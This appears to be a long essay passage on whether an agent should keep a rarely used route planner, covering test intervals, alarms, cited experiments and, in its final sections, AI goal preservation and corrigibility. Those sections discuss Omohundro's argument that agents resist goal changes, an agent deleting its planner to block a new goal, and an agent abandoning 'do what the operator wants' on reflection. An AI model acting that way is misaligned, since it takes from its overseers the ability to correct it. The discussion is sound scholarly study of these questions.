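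Fruit flies kept at a constant 18 °C for 28 generations did not lose their plasticity, the ability to respond to temperature. Fragata and colleagues (2015), in *Keeping your options open*, brought the flies into the laboratory from three parts of Europe and periodically tested them at 13, 18 and 23 °C. The researchers had expected the plasticity to disappear, according to their own summary, UABDivulga's *Persistence of Phenotypic Plasticity* (2016). The pattern of response changed for some adult traits, such as the number of eggs at each temperature, but not for juvenile ones. *Environmental heterogeneity does not affect levels of phenotypic plasticity in natural populations* reports similar results for another species after more than 100 generations in the laboratory, except that the laboratory flies' development time had become less plastic.

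Twenty-eight generations are too few for random mutation to erode an unused ability much. If $m$ were 1 in 100,000, $1/m$ would be 100,000 generations. The flies therefore suggest that keeping this ability did little to reduce their fitness, but they don't show that an unused ability lasts indefinitely. *Is phenotypic plasticity use it or lose it* also finds no clear evidence that plasticity always reduces fitness.

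The copepods lost their plasticity much too quickly for mutation to be the cause. As they adapted to harsh new conditions, selection changed many of their genes at the same time, and some of those changes probably reduced plasticity as a side effect. Roy, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2025) found in *Reduction in thermal plasticity of life history traits* that fruit flies under strong selection for cold also lost plasticity. The experiments used different species and measured different things, so the comparison isn't conclusive, but it suggests that rapid adaptation is a bigger threat to an unused ability than disuse. An operator should therefore test a stored planner after any major change to the carts or software, even if the next scheduled test is months away.

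### From lineages to a single agent

These results concern lineages, in which individuals with an advantage leave more descendants. A single agent doesn't face this competition. Agents without planners could displace those with planners only if the operator ran many agents and kept copying the ones that were cheapest to run.

Evolution also can't plan ahead. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019) explain in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against* that selection among individuals acts only on differences within a generation. If the environment takes longer than a generation to change, an individual gains nothing from an ability that will save its distant descendants. An operator can anticipate the change and pay for storage now, so the loss of an ability in nature isn't evidence that keeping it would have been a mistake.

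The numbers in Masel and colleagues' model don't transfer to the warehouse either. A generation has no fixed equivalent in days, and a population without plasticity dies in the model, while a warehouse without a planner loses 3,000 units. Applied literally, the $18/\theta$ rule would require an untended copy to last 18,000 days, or 49 years. The operator has much cheaper ways to keep the planner reliable, because computers can copy files almost perfectly and an engineer can find and repair a fault at any time.

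The sum $m+s/2$ does carry over. Accidental damage and the temptation to save money both shorten the life of an unused component, so protecting its file from disk faults does little good if a manager is about to delete it.

Dormant microbes also show that some activity during storage can be useful. *Evolution with a seed bank* (Shoemaker and Lennon, 2018) describes how spores protect their DNA with special proteins and a low water content, then repair it when they revive. Other dormant bacteria lack this protection, and some keep repairing their DNA throughout dormancy, using little energy. Researchers have found signs of this in bacteria from permafrost half a million years old. Shoemaker and Lennon suggest that continued repair may be better for long-term survival than shutting down completely. The equivalent for a planner is to run it occasionally, check whether it works and fix any faults.

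### How often to test the planner

Frequent tests are expensive, but infrequent ones can leave the operator relying on a broken copy of the planner. Suppose each test costs $c = 10$ units, and the operator can cheaply repair any fault a test reveals. Tests $T$ days apart then cost $c/T$ units a day.

A copy that fails between two tests stays broken until the next one. Failures are equally likely at any point in the interval, so the copy is broken for about $\mu T/2$ of the time. If a change comes while it is broken, the operator loses the $D-A=2{,}950$ units that a working copy would have saved. The average daily cost of testing and of undetected faults together is therefore

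$$\frac{c}{T}+\lambda(D-A)\frac{\mu T}{2}=\frac{10}{T}+0.001475\,T$$

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest when the two are equal, which gives

$$T^*=\sqrt{\frac{2c}{\lambda\mu(D-A)}}=\sqrt{\frac{20}{0.00295}}\approx82\text{ days}$$

At that interval, tests cost about 0.12 units a day and undetected faults another 0.12, for a total of 0.24. The copy works about 96% of the time.

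Even if all of this comes on top of the 1 unit a day for storage, storing the planner still gains about 1.71 units a day, down from 1.95. Its advantage over deletion is about 854 units, compared with 483 for a copy that nobody tests. Storage breaks even when changes come about once in seven years, rather than once in eight.

The operator doesn't need to get the interval exactly right. Testing every 41 days or every 165 days raises the total only to about 0.30 units a day. The best interval shrinks with the square root of the failure rate, so a failure rate four times as high only halves it. Tests that take more work should be run less often. If each test took 90 units' worth of an engineer's work, the best interval would be about 247 days and the total 0.73 units a day, so testing every 90 days would be wasteful.

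These figures assume that a test finds every fault. A checksum takes almost no effort, but it can't detect an outdated map or a cart that no longer accepts the planner's commands. A fuller test would load the copy on a spare machine using the same routine as in an emergency, connect it to simulated versions of the current carts, and have it plan some recent trips. An engineer could then compare the predicted travel times with the recorded ones. The test should include a closed corridor, because a planner that has lost its ability to search might still do well on the usual trips.

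Faults that the test misses accumulate because nobody repairs them. If the test missed a quarter of all faults, the chance that the copy contained an undetected fault would reach 22% after 1,000 days. In present value, those faults would cost the operator about 164 units, compared with about 121 units for the whole schedule of tests and the risk between them. It can therefore be worth paying more for a test that closely resembles real use.

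A second copy reduces the risk between tests if the two fail independently. If testing both takes 20 units, the best interval between tests is about 217 days, and the total falls from 0.24 to about 0.14 units a day. The second copy is worth having if storing it takes less than 0.1 units a day. But some failures affect both copies. If the map is outdated, it will be outdated in both, and a backup that automatically mirrors the original will repeat an accidental deletion. If half of all failures affected both copies, the second one would save nothing.

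Some faults are expensive to repair. Suppose each costs $F$ units. Repairing the planner is worthwhile if a working copy is then worth more than the repair, allowing for the cost of similar repairs in future:

$$\frac{1.71-0.001F}{0.002}>F$$

This holds if $F$ is below about 570 units. If new carts make the old planner so outdated that fixing it would take 800 units of work, the operator should stop storing it and accept the risk of having to build a new one.

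## Deciding when to bring the planner back

While the warehouse planner is in storage, it can't detect that the north corridor has closed. Something else has to detect the closure, using much less computation than the planner. Loading the planner every morning to see whether it would help takes 50 units a day, more than twice as much as keeping it loaded.

In principle, the agent should load the planner when the value of computation, added up over the trips the planner would plan, outweighs the resources needed to reactivate it. In practice, the agent needs an easily checked sign that the rules have stopped working.

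### Signs that the rules are failing

Disagreement among several copies of the rules is one such sign. The designer trains the copies on the same trips but starts each from different random values. The copies choose the same route on a usual trip because the training data largely determine it. When an order comes from a newly built aisle, which the training trips did not cover, four copies may choose four different routes.

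The agent can also look for failed predictions. The warehouse rules don't include any, but the planner can list expected travel times before it goes into storage, which makes a long delay obvious. Smaller changes take longer to detect because trip times vary. Suppose trip times have a standard deviation of 2 minutes, and a change adds 1 minute to each of 15 daily trips. After one day, the average is about two standard errors above normal, which happens by chance roughly one day in 40. After four days, it is nearly four standard errors above normal, which almost never happens by chance.

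Stalled progress is easier to measure because the agent doesn't need a list of expected times. If a cart hasn't got any closer to its station for two minutes, something is probably wrong. But this check misses carts that arrive by a bad route.

Finally, someone can tell the agent about a change. If a manager announces a new layout a week ahead, the operator has time to load the planner before any delivery is late, which none of the other signs allow. This works only if the manager knows that the agent needs to be told.

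### A switch that learns when to plan

In *When to Plan*, Labiosa and Hanna (2026) trained a switch that uses disagreement and progress to choose between fast rules and a planner. The rules were four neural networks trained to imitate the planner on half of the tasks, so the other half were unfamiliar. The planner searched ahead with a perfect model of the environment and could make short, medium or long plans. Each action took one unit of time, and planning added half a unit for every step of the plan. The score was minus the total time, so scores closer to zero are better.

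The switch received an uncertainty score from the four networks, the distance to the goal, its own previous choice, and the same information from the last few decisions. It did not receive the state of the environment. If it had, it would have needed to handle situations unlike any in its training, which was also the problem with the rules.

Labiosa and Hanna tested the switch in five environments. Box Push is a small version of Sokoban with three boxes. In DoorKey the agent has to fetch a key and unlock a door, and in Fetch it moves a robot arm around obstacles. In the fourth environment it finds its way through a maze, and in the fifth it steers continuously around objects. They repeated the training with 30 random seeds and tested each result on 300 episodes. The table compares the switch with fixed strategies and with versions of the switch that lacked one of its inputs.

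| Environment | Full switch | Rules only | Always planning, best length | Switch without uncertainty | Switch without history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box Push | −24.3 | −133.0 | −44.7 | −73.9 | −110.7 |
| DoorKey | −25.1 | −135.2 | −27.2 | −27.9 | −26.1 |
| Fetch | −12.2 | −132.4 | −30.0 | −16.1 | −21.1 |
| Maze | −19.3 | −56.2 | −24.5 | −25.0 | −19.1 |
| Navigation | −39.6 | −140.8 | −41.2 | −41.2 | −40.7 |

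The full switch beat every fixed strategy in all five environments, though only narrowly in DoorKey and Navigation. The share of choices for which it used the rules ranged from 20% in Navigation to 77% in Fetch.

Without the uncertainty score, most of this advantage disappears. The switch does about as well as an agent that always plans in DoorKey, Maze and Navigation, and much worse in Box Push. Mistakes in Box Push can be permanent, because a box pushed into the wrong corner can't be moved out. An agent that is bad at detecting when it needs the planner may therefore do worse than one that always plans.

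History matters most on Box Push too, presumably because the switch needs it to detect whether the rules are making progress. In the other four environments, removing history or uncertainty has similar effects on average. But removing the distance to the goal improved the Box Push score to −20.9, and removing the previous choice improved the Navigation score to −37.9.

The switch also chose the planner less often when Labiosa and Hanna raised the cost of planning, though it kept about the same mix of short, medium and long plans. When they made the results of actions slightly random, its use of the rules rose from about 45% to 70%, mostly replacing long plans. The agent carried out each plan to the end without checking it, so errors had more time to build up in long plans.

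### When the rules learn from the planner

In a further experiment on Box Push, DoorKey and Maze, the agent kept updating its rules from the planner's plans. As the rules improved, their uncertainty fell and the switch called the planner less often. By the end, the agent had stopped planning altogether.

This was the right result, because the rules had learned the tasks. But the agent now has a planner it never calls, like the warehouse agent. Labiosa and Hanna leave open whether the switch would detect it if the rules got worse, for instance because the network lost something it had learned or was too small to hold everything it needed.

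The switch might not bring the planner back when the agent needs it. The uncertainty score doesn't measure errors, so it would stay low if all four networks forgot the same thing and confidently made the same mistake. The switch might also stop responding to high scores if it keeps training through a long period in which it receives only low ones. A designer could avoid this second problem by ending the switch's training once it works, or by regularly giving it unfamiliar tasks in simulation.

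### Rules that are wrong but agree

In the environments where the agent chose from a fixed list of actions, Labiosa and Hanna calculated the uncertainty as

$$u=-\sum_j \bar P_j\ln \bar P_j$$

where $\bar P_j$ is the probability of action $j$, averaged over the networks. If two copies of the warehouse rules are certain that a cart should go north and two are certain that it should go south, $u$ is 0.69. If all four are certain that it should go north, $u$ is zero, whether or not the north corridor is open.

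The warehouse rules choose a route based on the aisle, the station and the time of day. None of these changes when the corridor closes, so each copy still gets familiar inputs and sends the cart north. Training more copies wouldn't help, because the closure makes them all wrong at once. If each of four copies were wrong on one trip in ten, all four would be wrong together as rarely as one trip in 10,000 only if their errors were independent.

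Disagreement between the copies can therefore reveal a change only if the change affects the rules' inputs. A camera image of a barrier across the corridor might make them disagree. If the change shows up only in the results, the agent has to check the results to detect it.

### Comparing predictions with results

HYDRA, an agent that watches for changes in its environment, does this systematically. Mohan, Piotrowski and colleagues (2023), in *A Domain-Independent Agent Architecture for Adaptive Operation in Evolving Open Worlds*, built it around a planner with an explicit model. After carrying out a plan, HYDRA compares what happened with what the model predicted:

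$$C=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\gamma^{i}\,\lVert s_i-\hat s_i\rVert$$

Here $s_i$ is the observed state at step $i$, $\hat s_i$ is the predicted state, and $n$ is the number of steps. The factor $\gamma$ is below 1, which gives less weight to later steps, where small measurement errors have had time to accumulate. If $C$ exceeds a threshold, HYDRA searches for a change to its model that would explain the observations.

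Mohan and colleagues tested this on a simulated cart that must keep a pole upright. After seven normal episodes, they made the cart ten times heavier. Performance fell to about 40% for agents with a planner and about 20% for agents that had learned responses without one. HYDRA recovered to nearly 100% in as few as six episodes. A learning agent without a planner had reached only about 40% after 300 more episodes.

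The results also show that an alarm should depend on how much a change affects performance. Doubling the strength of gravity hardly affected HYDRA's performance, and it attempted no repairs. At about eight times normal gravity, nothing could keep the pole up, but HYDRA went on trying to repair its model. A failed prediction shows that something has changed, but it doesn't show that planning will help. If deliveries are still failing a few days after the planner is loaded, the warehouse agent should call a person.

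HYDRA has two other monitors, which Mohan and colleagues tested in a version of the game Angry Birds. One is meant to detect unknown objects. It recognised all 13 familiar types perfectly, but when the researchers added an orange bird, it confidently misclassified it as the familiar red one. The mistake did little harm because the agent could still play.

The other monitor predicts the score for each shot and measures its error. Mohan and colleagues rated it by the probability that a shot from a changed game gives a larger error than one from a normal game, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probability was 0.91 when gravity stopped affecting the birds and between 0.76 and 0.87 for three other changes. For the remaining five, which included a new kind of block and a sudden storm, it was between 0.53 and 0.55. Because a monitor's accuracy can vary this much between changes, an operator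 who tests it on only one kind may badly misjudge it.

HYDRA's planner never stops running, so HYDRA always has a fresh prediction to compare with the result. With its planner in storage, the warehouse agent has only the list of expected times, which covers the usual trips and gradually goes out of date. The list is enough to detect a closed corridor, but it doesn't help with a new aisle that isn't on it, where disagreement among the rules would work better.

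### A slow observer that checks on a schedule

Another solution is to have a slow, general system check the agent's work from time to time, whether or not anything seems wrong. *RoboThink* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does this with simulated robot arms. A fast network produces the arm's movements in short chunks. A large language model, usually Claude Opus 5.5, checks the robot after each of the first three chunks and then after every fourth. It compares the commanded movements with the actual ones and sends a correction such as "push right, slightly". The language model diagnoses more than it plans, but it is the slow, general part of the system.

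Zhang and colleagues added a small error, or drift, to every command. The fast network had no way of knowing about it.

| | Success, constant drift | Success, random drift | Median time per success | Tokens read per episode |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast network alone | 0.09 | 0.42 | 11 seconds | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra controlling the robot | 0.78 | 0.84 | 2.1 minutes | 1.2 million |
| Fast network with Claude Opus 5.5 checking | 0.87 | 0.84 | 55 seconds | 8,000 |

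The occasional checks worked at least as well as having a stronger language model control the robot throughout, and used less than a hundredth of the text. Much of the benefit came from a simple table of commanded and actual movements. A language model that received only this table, without the images, still raised success to 0.78 and 0.76 at about a tenth of a cent per check.

Without drift, the checks lowered success from 0.96 to 0.89, and Zhang and colleagues note that the language model sometimes raised false alarms. The tests used nine tasks with 5 or 15 starting positions each, so this difference may amount to only a few episodes. If the measured rates are accurate, checking raises overall success only when constant drift affects more than about one episode in 12, or random drift more than one in seven. A robot that rarely drifts would do better with fewer checks or an observer that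 raises alarms less readily.

Drift that changed during an episode was harder to handle. When the drift reversed direction, checking raised success from 0.09 to 0.71, but only after Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the language model's instructions warning that the drift might change. When drift first appeared partway through an episode, success rose from 0.74 to 0.84.

The same system can act on outside instruction. In one test, the robot received the wrong task, and only the language model had the one the user wanted. The robot did the wrong task well, so its movements gave no sign of a problem. It never completed the right task alone, but it did so in 96% of episodes with the language model's help. This required the robot to retrace its own movements before starting again. When it waited to retrace them until the language model had reported that it was off task, it succeeded in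 only 56% to 76% of episodes.

Noticing a problem helps only if the rest of the agent can use the planner's answer. When Zhang and colleagues included the corrections in the instructions to a network that hadn't been trained to follow corrections, success under random drift fell from 0.42 to 0.16. The warehouse operator should therefore check that the carts will accept the planner's route in place of the one their rules chose.

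### Why most alarms are false

Suppose the warehouse agent checks an alarm once a day. The alarm goes off 99% of the time when a relevant change has happened and 1% of the time when nothing has changed. Relevant changes happen once every 1,000 days on average.

In 100,000 days there are about 100 changes, and the alarm catches 99 of them the same day. There are also 99,900 days without a change, which produce 999 false alarms. The chance that any particular alarm is real is therefore

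$$\frac{99}{99+999}\approx 9\%$$

The alarm is accurate, but changes are so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones by ten to one. Loading the planner takes 50 units, so if the operator loads it at every alarm, the 0.01 false alarms a day take about 0.01 × 50 = 0.5 units a day. An operator who has loaded the planner for nothing ten times in a row may also ignore the next alarm.

The 1% of changes that the alarm misses matter much less. A new layout lasts, so the alarm has another chance the next day.

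Waiting for a second alarm can help a lot. If false alarms on different days are independent, two in a row happen only once in 10,000 days. The operator would then see about 10 false alarms for every 100 real changes, so about 91% of alarms would be real. False alarms would lose only 0.005 units a day. Waiting adds a day of bad routes after each change, which loses 60 units, or an average of 0.06 a day. HYDRA uses a similar rule in the game Angry Birds. Unless it sees an unknown object, it adapts only after its prediction monitor or its score monitor has exceeded its threshold for more than three episodes in a row.

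However, false alarms often have lasting causes. A holiday rush, for example, slows every cart for a week. If half of all false alarms continued into a second day, waiting would remove only the other half, and those that remained would still cost about 0.25 units a day. It would then be better to send a worker to check the corridors. If each check costs 5 units, false alarms would cost 0.05 units a day.

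### How often to check

How often an agent should check depends on how fast the world changes. In 1990 Martha Pollack and Marc Ringuette introduced Tileworld, a simulated grid in which an agent scores points by pushing tiles into holes that appear and disappear. Experimenters can vary how quickly the holes come and go to test how often an agent should stop to reconsider its plan.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff used a simplified version in 1991 to compare "bold" agents, which finished each plan before making another, with "cautious" agents, which reconsidered after every step. The bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because the cautious ones spent time reconsidering and rarely changed what they did as a result. In a quickly changing world, the bold agents kept heading for holes that had already gone, so the cautious agents did better. Agents could also improve by reconsidering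 when particular events occurred, such as the disappearance of the hole they were heading for, just as the warehouse agent can reconsider when an alarm goes off.

The same trade-off applies to how often the warehouse agent checks its alarm. Each check has a 1% chance of a false alarm that costs 50 units, so it costs 0.5 units on average. If checks are $T$ days apart, a change goes unnoticed for about $T/2$ days, at 60 units a day. The daily cost of both is

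$$\frac{0.5}{T}+0.001\times60\times\frac{T}{2}=\frac{0.5}{T}+0.03\,T$$

This is lowest when $T$ is about 4 days, at 0.24 units a day, compared with 0.53 for daily checks. A check that pools four days of trips should also be more accurate than one based on a single day. The best interval would fall to 1.3 days if changes came ten times as often, and rise to 13 if they came a tenth as often. A rough estimate of the rate is enough, as it is for tests of the stored copy.

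A four-day interval would be too long if a bad route could block a fire exit. In that case, the agent should check constantly and accept more false alarms.

### The total bill

With a daily alarm, the costs of holding a planner that the agent can actually use are as follows.

| Item | Units per day |
|---|---|
| Storage | 1.00 |
| Testing, and faults between tests | 0.24 |
| False alarms | 0.50 |
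| **Total** | **1.74** |
| Expected saving when a change comes | 2.95 |

Storing the planner still gains 1.21 units a day, so storing it is worth about 605 units more than deleting it. The original figure, which didn't account for testing and alarms, was 975.

The break-even point moves further. Storage alone was worthwhile if changes came more often than once in 2,950 days. With the full bill, they have to come more often than about once in 1,750 days, or a little under five years. (Dividing 2,950 by 1.74 gives about 1,700 days, but an operator who expects fewer changes can also test the planner less often, which saves a little.)

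This calculation slightly understates the value of storing the planner, because it assumes that an operator without a stored planner has no alarm. That operator also needs to know when to start a rebuild, and would have to investigate each alarm before spending 3,000 units.

On the other hand, it assumes that the alarm can eventually detect every relevant change. If the alarm could never detect 40% of them, as might happen with confident rules and a narrow set of measurements, the planner would stay in storage through those changes and save nothing. The expected saving would fall to 1.77 units a day, barely more than the bill.

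In a warehouse that changes once in 2,000 days, whether the planner is worth keeping depends on the quality of the alarm. With the daily alarm, storing the planner loses about 0.2 units a day. If the operator waits for a second alarm and false alarms are independent, storing it gains nearly 0.3 units a day, even after accounting for the extra day of bad routes.

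## Allowing for a change of goals

The warehouse agent may need its planner if its goals change, even if every corridor is still open. The planner's value then depends on the kind of change.

If a fallen pallet blocks an aisle, the agent needs a new way to reach the same goal. If the operator announces that saving battery power now matters more than speed, the agent's instructions change, but its final goal, the one it pursues for its own sake, is still to do what the operator asks. If the designer instead built the agent to value quick deliveries for their own sake, and the owners replace that aim with keeping carts away from people, the agent has a new final goal.

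### What a rule leaves out

The rule for aisle 12 sends carts north. Suppose that route takes 4 minutes and uses 9 units of battery power because of a ramp, while the southern route takes 5 minutes and uses 5 units. Once saving battery power matters more than saving time, carts should go south, but the rule stores only the direction north.

A blocked aisle affects only the rules that send the agent through it, whereas a new priority could make any rule wrong. Many rules may still be right, since the quickest route is often also the most economical, but the agent can't tell which ones without comparing routes again.

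A planner can take the new goal as an input, so it finds the southern route once the designer changes its evaluation. This works only if the planner's model covers what the new goal depends on. A map with travel times but no slopes can't predict battery use, so someone would first have to measure it. An operator who wants a stored planner to work with new goals should therefore record more about the warehouse than today's goal requires.

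### Preference for flexibility

Economists have studied how to choose today when tomorrow's preferences are uncertain, including Tjalling Koopmans in *On Flexibility of Future Preference* (1962). In a later discussion at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, he described a decision-maker who accepts a present sacrifice to "leave open more doors in the future". For example, a country might build equipment that can make many kinds of goods, even though specialised equipment would be more economical if the country knew what it would be making. He thought the idea important but hard to formalise, and said his own attempt had not got very far.

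Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, modeled an agent that first chooses a set of options and later picks one from it. If the agent knew its future tastes, a set would be worth exactly as much as its best option. Kreps instead allowed two sets combined to be worth more than either alone. He assumed that the agent ranks all sets consistently, and that a set is at least as good as any of its subsets. He also assumed that if adding some options to a set doesn't make it more valuable, adding them to a larger set that contains it doesn't either.

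For a finite number of options, an agent meets these conditions exactly when it ranks sets by a formula of this kind:

$$V(X)=\sum_{s\in S}\max_{x\in X}U(x,s)$$

$X$ is the set of options, $S$ is a list of possible future tastes, and $U(x,s)$ is the value of option $x$ under taste $s$, weighted by how much that taste counts today. The agent finds the highest value of $U(x,s)$ in $X$ for each taste and adds up these values.

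Suppose the operator is equally likely to care about speed or battery power next year, and the agent could keep any of three rulebooks. The table gives the value of each rulebook in units per day.

| Rulebook | If speed matters | If battery power matters | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 100 | 40 | 70 |
| Frugal | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Compromise | 80 | 70 | 75 |

An agent that can keep only one rulebook should keep the compromise. If it can keep two, the fast and frugal rulebooks together are worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100, because the agent can use whichever suits the operator. The gain of 25 units over the compromise is the quasi-option value of choosing after learning the operator's priority. Adding the compromise to this pair gains nothing.

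The planner is like a very large set, since it can produce fast routes, frugal ones or anything in between. However, two rulebooks do just as well here and may take fewer resources to keep. If the operator can list every likely priority in advance, storing a rulebook for each is an alternative to storing the planner. The planner is more useful for priorities nobody listed, such as keeping carts off a floor that has started to crack. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) notes that Kreps later reinterpreted his model as one of unforeseen contingencies.

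Choices between sets don't reveal how likely the agent thinks each taste is. For example, a 0.5 chance of a taste under which an option is worth 100 adds 50 to a set's expected value, and so does a 0.25 chance of a taste under which it is worth 200. Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, show how to recover the probabilities by combining the agent's choice of a set with its later choices from that set. They also identify when an agent has overlooked a taste that it later has. An agent that never considered battery power would value the fast rulebook alone and the pair equally, at 100, so it would see no reason to keep the frugal rulebook or a planner.

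Kreps's formula counts the satisfaction of every possible future taste as a gain today. That is reasonable for an agent whose final goal is to serve the operator, because the operator's next priority is a fact the agent doesn't yet know, like the state of a corridor. The formula isn't reasonable for an agent that would regard some of its own future tastes as mistakes. Dekel and colleagues extend the model to agents that sometimes prefer to commit themselves, so that a larger set of options can be worse than a smaller one.

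### Judging a new final goal by the old one

Let $u_0$ be the value of an action by the agent's present final goal. If the goal later changes, a planner will choose the action $a_1$ that is best by the new goal, while the rules would have chosen $a_{\text{rule}}$. By the agent's present goal, having the planner at that point is worth

$$u_0(a_1)-u_0(a_{\text{rule}})$$

The planner's value after a change of goals can be negative when measured by the old goal. Suppose the agent values quick deliveries for their own sake, and its rules produce deliveries worth 100 units a day. The rules don't depend on the goal, so they would still produce quick deliveries after the owners changed it. A planner working for the new goal would hold carts back whenever people were in the aisles, and the slower deliveries might be worth only 60 units a day by the old goal. The planner would then be worth −40 units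 a day by that goal, so the agent could protect its present goal from the change by deleting the planner.

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2007) that advanced AI systems would generally protect their goals. He calls this one of several "drives", meaning tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. He reasons that an agent chooses actions by their expected effect on its present goals. If its goals changed, it would pursue the new ones in everything it did, usually at the expense of the old ones, so it will try to prevent the change. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a book-loving agent that an arsonist persuades to burn books. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a chess-playing robot resists even the milder change of adding checkers to its goals, because it would then play less chess.

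Omohundro allows some exceptions. An agent might accept new goals if the alternative were worse. For example, to avoid destruction, a defeated military system might accept changes that preserve some of its original goals. An agent might also adopt a desire for retaliation to deter attackers, a case Omohundro credits to Carl Shulman.

The exception most like deleting a planner arises when storing goals takes significant resources. An agent might then delete the parts of its goals that it doesn't expect to use. Omohundro thought this unlikely to matter much, but wrongly deleting part of a goal would be harder to correct than wrongly deleting a planner. If the warehouse agent deleted its concern for frozen goods because none had ever arrived, it would let the first shipment melt and have no reason to want the concern back. An agent that deleted its planner could still care about the deliveries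 it was failing to make, and so have a reason to restore the planner.

### Whether a rational agent must keep its goals

Philosophers disagree about how strong this argument is. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, claim that an agent can be rational in choosing means without preserving its goals. An agent that abandons a goal no longer has it, so the agent isn't failing to pursue one of its own goals.

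In an online discussion of the paper, a critic gives a simplified version of one of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. Southan and his co-authors say she can leave the button unpressed without being irrational. She doesn't paint on the second day, but by then she no longer wants to. The critic replies that she makes her mistake on the first day, when she still has the goal but declines to take a step necessary to achieve it.

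The answer depends on what it means to have a goal. Another participant distinguishes two things that an agent might maximise:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_0(s_t)\Big]\qquad\text{or}\qquad\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t V_t(s_t)\Big]$$

Here $s_t$ is the state of the world at time $t$, $V_0$ measures how good that state is by the agent's present goals, and $V_t$ measures how good it is by the goals the agent will have at time $t$. An agent that maximises the first sum has Omohundro's reason to protect its goals. If Marian cares what colour the wall ends up, she is such an agent, and the critic is right about her.

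An agent that maximises the second sum would be willing to keep a planner for its future goals, but it would also want to give itself very easy goals. The warehouse agent could decide to value parked carts, and would then need neither planner nor rules. When someone else in the discussion raised this problem, Southan replied that his argument is only that giving up a goal doesn't frustrate anything, and isn't about what would satisfy an agent most. He also accepts that an AI might preserve its goals for reasons other than the one he criticises, for example because its designers made it resemble humans in this respect.

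Other work supports a weaker tendency. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even if an agent's desires are selected at random, rationality biases it towards preserving them. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that no leading defence of such claims makes them strong enough to support the conclusion that AI systems will disempower humanity. The decision about the planner doesn't require such a strong claim. If an agent might value its planner less than its owners do, the owners have a reason not to let it decide whether to delete the planner.

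### Treating a new goal as something learned

An agent might instead be unsure whether its present goal is right. It could then welcome a later change of goal as a correction, and keep the planner to pursue the new goal.

In *On The Uncertainty of Future Preferences*, the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen (1974) analyses a version of this idea for long-range planning. He points out that Americans gave more weight to the environment when judging energy policy in 1973 than they had in 1953. He imagines a committee that reviews a policy at regular intervals. Usually such a committee assumes that its current preferences are permanent, makes the best plan by them, and repeats the process when its preferences change. This requires no forecast of opinion, but it can lead to commitments that later members find disastrous. Witsenhausen observes that decision-makers often reject the supposedly optimal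 plan for a more flexible one. His "hindsight criterion", which judges today's plan by the preferences the committee is expected to have at the end, would justify that choice.

The criterion makes sense if there is a right answer and the committee's knowledge of it improves with experience. Witsenhausen calls that assumption optimistic and thinks historians would accept it at best as a slight trend amid vast fluctuations.

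The warehouse agent can calculate how much it must trust a change of goal before welcoming it. Suppose pursuing the right final goal is worth 100 units a day and pursuing the wrong one is worth 60. If the agent's present goal has a probability $p$ of being right, by the agent's own estimate, keeping it is worth $60+40p$ on average. If the new goal would be right with probability $q$, changing is worth $60+40q$, so the agent should welcome the change only if $q$ exceeds $p$. With $p$ at 0.7, the agent expects 88 units a day from its present goal. A new goal that follows a careful safety review might have a $q$ of 0.9 and be worth 96, while one that results from tampering might have a $q$ of 0.2 and be worth 68.

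This condition is stricter than the one ordinary information has to meet. Someone who receives an unreliable forecast can ignore it, which is why the quasi-option value is never negative. But an agent that has acquired a bad final goal won't ignore it, because it now uses that goal to decide what to do.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises two related problems for the Off-Switch Game, a model in which AI agents defer to humans because they are uncertain what humans prefer. First, an agent might not value learning. Free information never lowers expected utility, but an agent that doesn't maximize expected utility may prefer to avoid it. Second, an agent that does value learning may still doubt that it will learn people's actual preferences. For the planner, this amounts to doubting that $q$ is high enough.

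Designers could try to build acceptance of a new goal directly into the agent. Arbital's *Utility indifference* describes the "switch problem", the problem of making an agent change goals when someone presses a button. The agent should want to keep the button and the machinery behind it, even if it can modify itself, but it shouldn't try to cause or prevent the press. For the warehouse, that machinery would include the planner. Arbital describes the problem as open and harder than it sounds.

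### When planning itself changes the goals

So far the change has come from outside the agent. *Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment* (Lucassen, Henry and colleagues, 2024) considers whether planning itself could lead an agent to change its goals. It describes a plan as a stack, with the broadest goals at the top and immediate steps at the bottom. The warehouse agent's stack might run from "do what the operator wants" through "deliver this order quickly" and "use the north corridor" to "send the cart now".

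If the corridor closes, a good planner drops the last two items and plans again from "deliver this order quickly". Lucassen and colleagues call this stepping back. They propose that an agent should do it if planning again from any item on the stack, with everything it now knows, would change its immediate priority. The agent wastes time if it steps back too early, because it works out the same plan again, or too late, because it keeps working on a plan it will abandon. Checking every level before every action would be too slow, so they expect capable agents only to approximate the rule.

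The rule applies to every item, including those at the top. Suppose the agent would abandon "do what the operator wants" if it thought carefully about that goal. Abandoning it would change what the agent does next, so under the rule it should reconsider the goal. An agent may therefore serve its operator reliably only because it never examines that goal, and lose this reliability as it becomes better at revising plans. Examining the goal does harm only if the agent would then abandon it.

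Lucassen and colleagues looked for early signs of both conditions in GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, language models now long out of date. To study stepping back, they asked the models to solve quadratic equations by factoring and to switch to the quadratic formula only if necessary. They periodically interrupted the models to ask whether a different approach would be better. GPT-4 became more likely to answer yes shortly before it switched, as the rule would predict, but GPT-3.5-turbo didn't.

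This is weak evidence. The answers varied considerably with the wording of the question, which Lucassen and colleagues chose arbitrarily. The equations were also meant to be impossible to factor, but two transcripts in the paper contain ones that factor easily, including $x^2-16x+39=0$. A model that switched methods on those equations was abandoning an approach that had worked.

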